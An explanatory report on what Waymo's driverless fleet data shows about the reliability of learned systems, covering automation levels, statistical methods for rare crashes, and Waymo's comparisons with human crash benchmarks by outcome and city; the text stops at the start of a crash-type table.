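# What self-driving fleet data shows about learned systems reaching very high reliability

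## Driverless fleets, learned driving software and how reliability is counted

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. The largest American service is run by Waymo, which started in 2009 as a project inside Google and is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. A month later, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, through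 June 2026.

Waymo's driving software is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Driverless fleets provide the largest public record of such systems doing safety-critical work without a person checking every action. That record is useful evidence on whether a learned system can do better than people at a job where people already fail very rarely and, if it can, how many years that takes and how much human support the system still needs afterwards. Anyone forecasting when general AI agents will work reliably on their own has to answer similar questions.

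### Levels of automation and the operating domain

Engineers and regulators use terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The standard defines the driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. It sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how much of the task the system performs and who takes over when something goes wrong.

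A Level 2 system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, both steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over on request. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after making that request. Very few cars have Level 3 features.

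At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "system drives, you ride." If a component fails, or conditions change beyond what the designers allowed for, a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, under all conditions, but IIHS notes that none exists. In the standard, "automated driving system", or ADS, means the hardware and software together at Level 3 and above.

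Waymo's cars are Level 4. A customer orders a ride by app, and the car drives to the pickup point, takes the passenger to the destination and goes on to the next job. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data compiled by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The term "rider-only" is therefore slightly misleading, since it includes many miles driven without a rider.

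The levels matter for statistics because a mile at Level 2 tests a person and a machine together. If the driver brakes in time, the software's mistake may not appear in the crash record. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) similarly argues that human supervisors can mask problems that only driverless operation exposes. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since some competitors built their systems up from driver assistance, but the logic is sound. The relevant miles here are therefore those driven with nobody at the wheel.

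A Level 4 system drives only inside its operating domain, which is the places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. SAE International's full term is "operational design domain". The domain can be very small, and one of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. It can also shrink and grow again, as it did when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Regulators can shrink it too. The rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the state limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars run.

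A reliability figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and an operator can improve it by avoiding difficult ones. For example, Waymo acknowledges that the cities behind its published crash rates get no appreciable snowfall, so those rates contain almost no information about driving in snow. Its service in Denver, where winter will provide some of that information, opened to the public only in September 2026.

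### Which parts of the driving are learned

The traditional design splits the software into four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). When a cyclist comes up behind a parked van, perception turns the sensor readings into two objects, the cyclist and the van, each with a position and a speed. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, in this case that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, perhaps slowing it to leave room. Control turns that path and speed into steering and braking.

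Some of these stages use learning more than others. In modular systems, path planning still relies mostly on rules, which often adapt poorly to varied real roads, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that the range of possible situations has no practical limit, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle by intuition. Problems also arise between stages, because a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still discard information the planner needed.

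End-to-end systems address both problems by training the whole chain, from sensor input to driving decision, to drive well. Early versions used a single network to turn camera images into steering angles. Many current ones keep intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect, such as a list of nearby objects, but train all the steps together to improve the final driving plan.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design of this mixed kind. One model combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, fast enough for split-second reactions. A second, slower model interprets unusual scenes. This vision-language model is trained on images and text and draws on the general knowledge in Google's Gemini. A third component uses the output of the other two to predict how other road users will move and generate a path for the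 car. Detailed maps are another input. These models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones that can.

A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block one that would break them or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as partly AI-based. So training shapes perception, prediction and planning, while fixed constraints remain mainly in the checking layer. A low crash rate in such a fleet is therefore the result of the trained models and the checking layer together, and the crash record does not separate their effects.

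### The long tail

Most driving is routine. The rest, known as the long tail, consists of a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so software that checks only for free space would drive past, whereas a sensible driver would turn around or take another street. Another example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site, where the officer's gestures can override the signals and lane markings.

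In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how rare these situations are. They searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo driving logs for scenes in categories such as construction zones, debris on the road and special vehicles. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers rejected most of those as too ordinary, leaving around 0.03% of the total. The remaining scenes include a scooter falling in the car's path and a flock of birds.

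That percentage depends on what the reviewers chose to call unusual, but it gives a sense of how often a large fleet meets rare scenes. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At 0.03%, about 10,000 of those would have been long-tail miles, or more than 100 a day. A private motorist might go months between such scenes.

Some rare situations also affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. In a filing to the state, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff in an operations centre to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The answer normally comes quickly, but 829 cars had been working in the affected area that evening, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars sat waiting at dark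 junctions until Waymo suspended the service. The software could handle a single dark signal, but an estimate that treats each trip as an independent draw would have missed the effect of hundreds going dark together.

### Counting nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. If *p* is the chance of failure, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*.

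Driving has no natural unit for counting successes, so a figure such as 99.9% needs a stated unit. The unit can be a second, a mile, a trip or a year, and the number of nines changes with the choice. For a constant failure rate *r* per mile, the chance of failing somewhere in *d* miles is close to *r* × *d* as long as that product is small. Within that range, the same driver has about one fewer nine when the unit is ten times longer.

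Waymo's safety page compares the company's reported crashes with a human benchmark drawn from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Human drivers there have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.67. Both rates count each vehicle involved in a crash in which anyone was hurt. The table converts them into several units.

| Unit of driving | Human drivers: chance of an injury crash | Nines | Waymo: chance of an injury crash | Nines |
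|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second at 30 mph | 1 in 32 million | 7.5 | 1 in 180 million | 8.3 |
| One mile | 1 in 265,000 | 5.4 | 1 in 1.5 million | 6.2 |
| One 10-mile trip | 1 in 26,500 | 4.4 | 1 in 150,000 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 miles, roughly a year for a private motorist | 1 in 27 | 1.4 | 1 in 150 | 2.2 |

Ordinary drivers, including tired and drunk ones, already achieve more than four nines of reliability per trip and more than five per mile, and a learned system has to beat that. The same driving amounts to only about one and a half nines per year. A claim that an AI system has "reached three nines" therefore means little without a unit, and comparing a car scored per mile with a software agent scored per task requires converting the scores to a common unit first.

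The gap between two drivers does not depend on the unit. Waymo's rate is about 5.6 times lower than the human rate, which is three-quarters of a nine in every row. Measured in nines, most of the improvement was needed just to match human drivers, and beating them by a margin that matters for public health took less than one more nine.

Reliability can also be measured across a whole fleet. Waymo's California cars covered about 360,000 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles held there, the fleet would have had one roughly every four days. Crashes can therefore appear in the news often even when the rate per trip is very low, and reports will become more frequent as the fleet grows, even if the software gets no worse.

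### Three kinds of failure

So far "failure" has meant a crash that hurts someone. Driverless cars fail in other ways, and California's regulators count them separately.

Crashes are the most serious and best-documented events, though definitions of a crash vary widely. California's figures for driverless fleets include any contact, however light. By that measure, Hubbard found that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, about nine times Waymo's published rate of injury crashes.

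A car can also break a traffic rule or block a road without a collision, for example by passing a stopped school bus or standing in front of a fire engine. These failures are harder to turn into a rate, partly because most violations by human drivers go unrecorded, which makes it hard to build a fair benchmark. Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule, and the company then has 72 hours to respond, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

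Finally, a car can stop and be unable to continue without human help. The state's utilities commission, the CPUC, already collected counts of collisions and citations before it required detailed reports of these "stoppage events". It later defined them as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area during the San Francisco blackout. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count is imperfect because, as Waymo points out, nobody can be certain that the help was needed unless someone reviews each stop by hand.

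Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California, or about once in every 20 trips of 10 miles. On trips of that length, the cars achieve little more than one nine of reliability at finishing without help, compared with more than five at avoiding an injury crash. Most of these stops probably caused only a short delay. But stopping to wait for a person is also one way a cautious system avoids crashing, so a company could lower its crash rate by having its cars stop more often. A crash rate alone therefore can't show how much of the safety came from the software and how much from the remote staff.

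## How many miles it takes to establish a low failure rate

Rates for the worst crashes are calculated from very few events. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for every road death, so a fleet that has driven a million miles without one could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. The number of miles needed to tell depends mainly on how rare the event is and how much the fleet's rate differs from the human rate.

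### From a count to a range of rates

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process. The model assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, λ, and that a crash in one mile does not change the chance in any other. Over *n* miles the expected number of crashes is λ*n*, and the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

With *k* = 0 this becomes e^(−λn), the chance of no crash at all. If the expected number of crashes, λn, is 3, that chance is about 5%. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. This is called the rule of three. A fleet with no deaths in 30 million miles could still have a true rate of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

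When the count is above zero, the same reasoning gives a range for the expected number. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the expected number that would produce a count this low or lower only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the expected number that would produce a count this high or higher only 2.5% of the time. For a count of 3, the limits are 0.6 and 8.8, so the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. For a count of 183, they are about 157 and 212.

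### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, four years before Waymo opened its service to the public. They considered a car that could drive anywhere a person can, so they compared it with all US traffic, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They assumed a constant failure rate and treated the human rate as exactly known.

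On those assumptions, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

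Real fleets have failures, and the number of miles needed then grows quickly. If a fleet's death rate is near that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. If the cars were truly 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. If they were 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

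Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release, and that conclusion has held up. Waymo reached 271.3 million rider-only miles by running a commercial service, and by March 2026 its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). RAND's hypothetical test fleet would take more than two months to drive 4 million miles. Most of Waymo's miles came after it decided to deploy, so it had to base that decision on other evidence.

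### Why a large gap is easier to prove

The miles needed for different events are easier to compare when converted to the number of events human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows how many of these events are needed for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cars are better than human drivers by any amount. The 5% and 20% rows follow Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. The others use exact Poisson probabilities because the study's approximation is inaccurate for small counts.

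| True reduction in the rate | Events expected from human drivers | Miles needed, deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles needed, serious-injury crashes (0.21 per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,350 | 215 billion | 11 billion |
| 20% | 124 | 11 billion | 590 million |
| 50% | 19 | 1.8 billion | 93 million |
| 80% | 6 | 580 million | 30 million |
| 95% | 3 | 275 million | 14 million |

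A crash count varies by chance by roughly its square root. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 crashes, an equally safe fleet could easily have 90 or 110, so a 50% improvement would be obvious but a 5% improvement would be lost in the noise. When the difference between the two crash rates is small, halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it. Even a fleet with no crashes has to drive far enough that human drivers would have had about three before its record shows, with 95% confidence, that it is safer (the "rule of three").

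The amount of human driving in the comparison matters much less. In an earlier count, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% below the human rate. That result would have been statistically significant even if the human rate had come from only 10 million miles, and beyond 100 million human miles the confidence interval barely changes. The number of crashes in the smaller group limits the precision, so the trillions of miles Americans drive each year don't make Waymo's mileage too small for the comparison.

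### Three crashes against 58

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%. That works out to about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The upper limit of the confidence interval for a count of 3 is 8.8, which is 15% of 58, so the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

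If Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be about 2 in a billion trillion, so luck is not a serious explanation. Errors in the data could be, but they would have to be large. If Waymo had missed half of its serious crashes and had also set the human benchmark twice too high, the corrected count would be 6 against a benchmark of 29. The upper limit for a count of 6 is 13.1, still 55% below that benchmark, so only larger errors could remove the advantage.

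The exact percentage is less reliable, because one more crash would have lowered it by 1.7 points. Waymo reported 92% at 170 million miles in March, so the rise to 95% at 271.3 million miles is not evidence that the software improved.

The record is weaker evidence when divided by city. The published rates imply that two of the three crashes were in San Francisco, one was in Phoenix and none were in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of the last three, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles than for Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over Waymo's Los Angeles mileage, and a fleet no safer than them would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. Over the Atlanta mileage they would have had 1.9, and such a fleet would have had a 15% chance of having none. Small samples can also make a fleet look worse than it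 is. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 4% higher than the human rate, on a sample it described as relatively small.

It takes fewer miles to show a reduction in crashes that are more common. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo already had statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes, although a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance.

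With five cities and many types of crash to choose from, a company might report whichever comparison happens to look good. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, recommends that companies publish their benchmarks in advance, along with the mileage at which they expect a clear result. This would constrain Waymo as much as any other company. Advance publication matters little for a difference as large as 3 against 58, but it matters a good deal for borderline results from a single city.

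### Why the same miles cannot settle deaths

The U.S. traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have barely enough evidence to show it was no worse than average. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two to about 570 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

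The expected number of fatal crashes is uncertain because the national rate is a poor match for city taxis. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found that the rate of vehicle involvement in fatal crashes per mile was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. On average, the rate was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, and 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays. When there are only a few crashes to compare, adjusting for differences this large can change the conclusion.

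Fatality rates can also use different units. If two cars collide and one person dies, the crash adds one death to the national count but two vehicles to a count of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Comparing a fleet's fatal-crash involvements per mile with national deaths per mile therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

The human death rate that a fleet is compared against also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. To show that it matches that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo had driven by June.

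### What other evidence can add

These calculations assume no prior knowledge of the car's safety, although no company would put a car on the road without some reason to think it safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much such reasons can shorten the test. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it with test results. Few people could justify a detailed set of beliefs about such a low failure rate, so the method requires only a partial one, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. It then makes the worst-case assumption about the rest. In this example, it assigns the remaining 10% of the probability to a failure rate right at the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect.

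For a test without deaths, the miles needed are then

n = ln(odds wanted ÷ odds at the start) / (p − ε)

where *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, has to improve the odds only 2.1 times, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts at 10% has to improve them 171 times, which takes 476 million. The RAND figure of 275 million lies between the two.

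So strong prior evidence can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but the safety claim then rests largely on the evidence for the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that evidence from simple safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. Waymo's checking layer has a similar role, but it is partly AI-based, so this argument applies only to the parts that don't use AI.

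A single death can also greatly weaken strong prior confidence. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among rates requires 1.15 billion. This is because 90% confidence that a car is very safe is compatible with the car being almost perfect. A death is nearly impossible for an almost perfect car, so when one happens, it becomes much more likely that the car is not very safe.

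Simulation can provide some prior evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

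Less severe crashes are much more numerous. Waymo's figures imply 183 injury crashes against 1,024 expected, a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Applying that reduction to deaths assumes that the same share of injury crashes is fatal whether software or a person is driving. The corresponding assumption fails for serious injuries. Among human drivers about one injury crash in 18 is serious, which would give Waymo around 10 serious crashes rather than 3. Differences in reporting may explain part of this gap. The assumption overestimates Waymo's serious crashes, but it could underestimate deaths.

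### New software and new cities

The Poisson model assumes one fixed rate, while Waymo keeps changing its software and adding territory. The interval from the pooled miles is still valid for the average rate, because independent Poisson counts with different rates add up to another Poisson count. The comparison of 3 against 58 is therefore sound for everything Waymo has driven, but it is weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Waymo defends pooling on the grounds that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. Both points are true, but the current release's rate could still differ from the average.

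Suppose a new release had serious-injury crashes at ten times Waymo's average rate. In its first 5 million miles, a little over a week's driving at the March pace, the expected number of such crashes would be about 0.55, with a 58% chance of none. If the rate of all injury crashes also rose tenfold, there would be about 33 instead of 3, and the company would notice quickly. But the company could take months to notice a problem that made only the rarest crashes more likely.

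*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the stopping rule in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. The rule fixes the test distance in advance at −ln(α) divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe system. When α is 5%, this is the rule of three. If a hazardous event forces a change to the system, the testers must start a new test, because extending the old one would raise the risk of passing an unsafe system. A company that had to restart a 275-million-mile test after each such change might never finish.

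Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many miles a new version of a car must drive if the old version's miles count only in part. In their earlier example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original car needed. The requirement is so high because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and can only compare it with its predecessor. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city.

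Changes of season raise a similar problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that goes from winter to summer driving in one city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The exact ratio depends on the numbers they chose, and they left software updates for later work. Still, the example suggests that miles driven before a change in driving conditions can count as evidence, but for far less than the same number driven afterward.

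One practical response is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such method, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits its early exposure and uses safe operation to justify each larger deployment.

### Errors that every car shares

The model also assumes that crashes are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, since one driver falling asleep does not make another fall asleep. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a situation that causes one car to fail will probably cause others that encounter it to fail too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore allows for both isolated and clustered failures when it assesses a fleet's miles.

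Correlation shrinks the effective size of a sample. If *m* cars experience the same event and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, they provide about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent cars. With a correlation of 0.1, the 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout provide about as much information as 10 independent cars.

The sample is even smaller for judging how the whole fleet copes with a blackout, because there was only one. Ordinary miles driven before and after it add almost no evidence about this. Even after ten blackouts on that scale without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious crash in the next one would be 26%.

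## Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's newest comparison with human drivers, which covers data through June 2026, shows that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported the comparison's release in September, and Waymo's safety page still showed these figures in late November.

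Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets, because many human crashes are never recorded. Waymo's own researchers developed its method in three peer-reviewed papers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues derived human crash rates from police reports in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied such benchmarks to Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. Kusano's team then extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

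### Counting Waymo's crashes

Since 2021, a federal Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. They must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so the reports include very minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Police records contain few human crashes that light, so comparing the raw totals would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

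Waymo takes its crash data from these public reports so that other researchers can repeat the analysis, and it publishes the report number of each crash it counts. But the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. As IIHS notes, Waymo volunteers its driverless miles and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate similar rates for them.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. Police records don't count human-driven vehicles in those situations either. The rule could exclude some harm, for example if a driver swerves to avoid a badly placed Waymo and hits a tree, but it excludes the same kind of harm when a person is driving.

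The comparison concentrates on these outcomes:

- **Any injury:** the report alleges that someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo.
- **Airbag deployment:** an airbag fired in any vehicle involved. Waymo also counts separately the crashes in which its own car's airbags fired.
- **Serious injury or worse:** a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

For injury outcomes, Waymo uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, because counting only its own passengers would ignore the other people its cars might hurt. To classify a crash as serious, it requests the police report for every crash it has reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal. If the report does not arrive before publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown", so the published count of three serious crashes could rise if any such cases are pending.

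Waymo concentrates on these outcomes because they matter more for safety than minor damage does, and because human records of them are more complete. The comparison for minor crashes is much less certain. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage or injury against several human benchmarks, and found a significant reduction in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others. The results depend heavily on how many minor human crashes go unreported. Waymo, citing NHTSA, puts the unreported share of property-damage crashes at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the human benchmark by about a third.

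### Estimating the human rate

The human benchmark uses state records of police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

Crash rates also vary within a county, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the outer parts of a county and 6 in the centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the outer parts. The county average is then 3. For a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5. The adjustment can be large, and it will often favour Waymo, since taxis tend to work in busy areas, but it is the right correction. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for each small area of the map, so outsiders can check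 it.

Waymo then corrects for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. NHTSA's estimate draws on police and insurance data and a national telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate has no confidence interval and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to it from 82% to 74%.

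The human rates for airbag crashes and serious injuries have no such correction. Waymo says nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, though some surely do. Leaving them out makes the human rate look lower than it is, so any error here probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

The final choice is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's record is like one driver's, because the company counts only its own cars and miles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as the average driver would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the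 lower rate.

Waymo also considered counting injured people per mile but rejected this, partly because the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash and not the number of people hurt. Also, as a fleet grows, more of its crashes involve two of its own cars, which lowers the number of injured people per fleet mile even if the cars drive no better.

Many of these choices follow the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation drawn up after a meeting of specialists in Washington. It recommends making the crash and mileage data for automated vehicles and human drivers comparable, understating the automated system's safety where a bias cannot be removed, and being careful about drawing conclusions on severe crashes from minor ones. It also recommends stating crashes per mile rather than miles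 per crash. The same gain in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. For example, a fleet that drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers manage 750,000 has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while a fleet that drives 500,000 where human drivers manage 250,000 has 50% fewer, although both gain 250,000 miles per crash.

Waymo employees helped write the checklist, so Waymo's compliance with it is not an independent endorsement. But the group also included researchers from IIHS, several universities, insurers and Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company. These researchers had good reason to object to rules that favoured Waymo.

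### Results by outcome and city

The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles, with Waymo's rate before the human benchmark in each cell.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious injury or worse | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
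| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |

The serious-injury rates are based on only three Waymo crashes, but the other outcomes have enough events to examine more closely. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 80 airbag crashes, 82% fewer than the 437 that human drivers would have had.

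Earlier studies found similar gaps. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80, although later work cites an 80% reduction for the same study. That rate corresponds to about three crashes, too few to show that Waymo drove better then than now. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* described Waymo's figures for Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, which showed 13 airbag crashes, compared with 78 expected for human drivers.

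The injury reductions range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that difference comes from the human benchmark, which varies by a factor of 3.4 between cities, while Waymo's own rate varies by a factor of 1.7. A high percentage reduction in one city is therefore poor evidence that the software drives especially well there.

San Francisco strongly affects the total because it accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes across the other four areas is about 73%. Without the 32% correction, it would be about 60% across those four areas and about 50% in Los Angeles alone.

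The airbag figures vary much less between cities, from 77% to 92%, and leaving out San Francisco lowers the overall reduction only to 81%. Human drivers in San Francisco have about 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 1.5 in Phoenix. This may be because San Francisco has more pedestrians and cyclists, whose injuries often involve no airbag, or because police in some cities record minor injuries more thoroughly than police in others. An airbag either fires or does not, so airbag counts depend less on local recording habits and need no correction for unreported crashes. That makes airbag deployment the most trustworthy of the common outcomes, and it supports a reduction of roughly 80%.

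### Results by type of crash

Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. This table shows crashes with any injury and omits a few types, so the rows do not add up to the overall totals of 183 and 1,024.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
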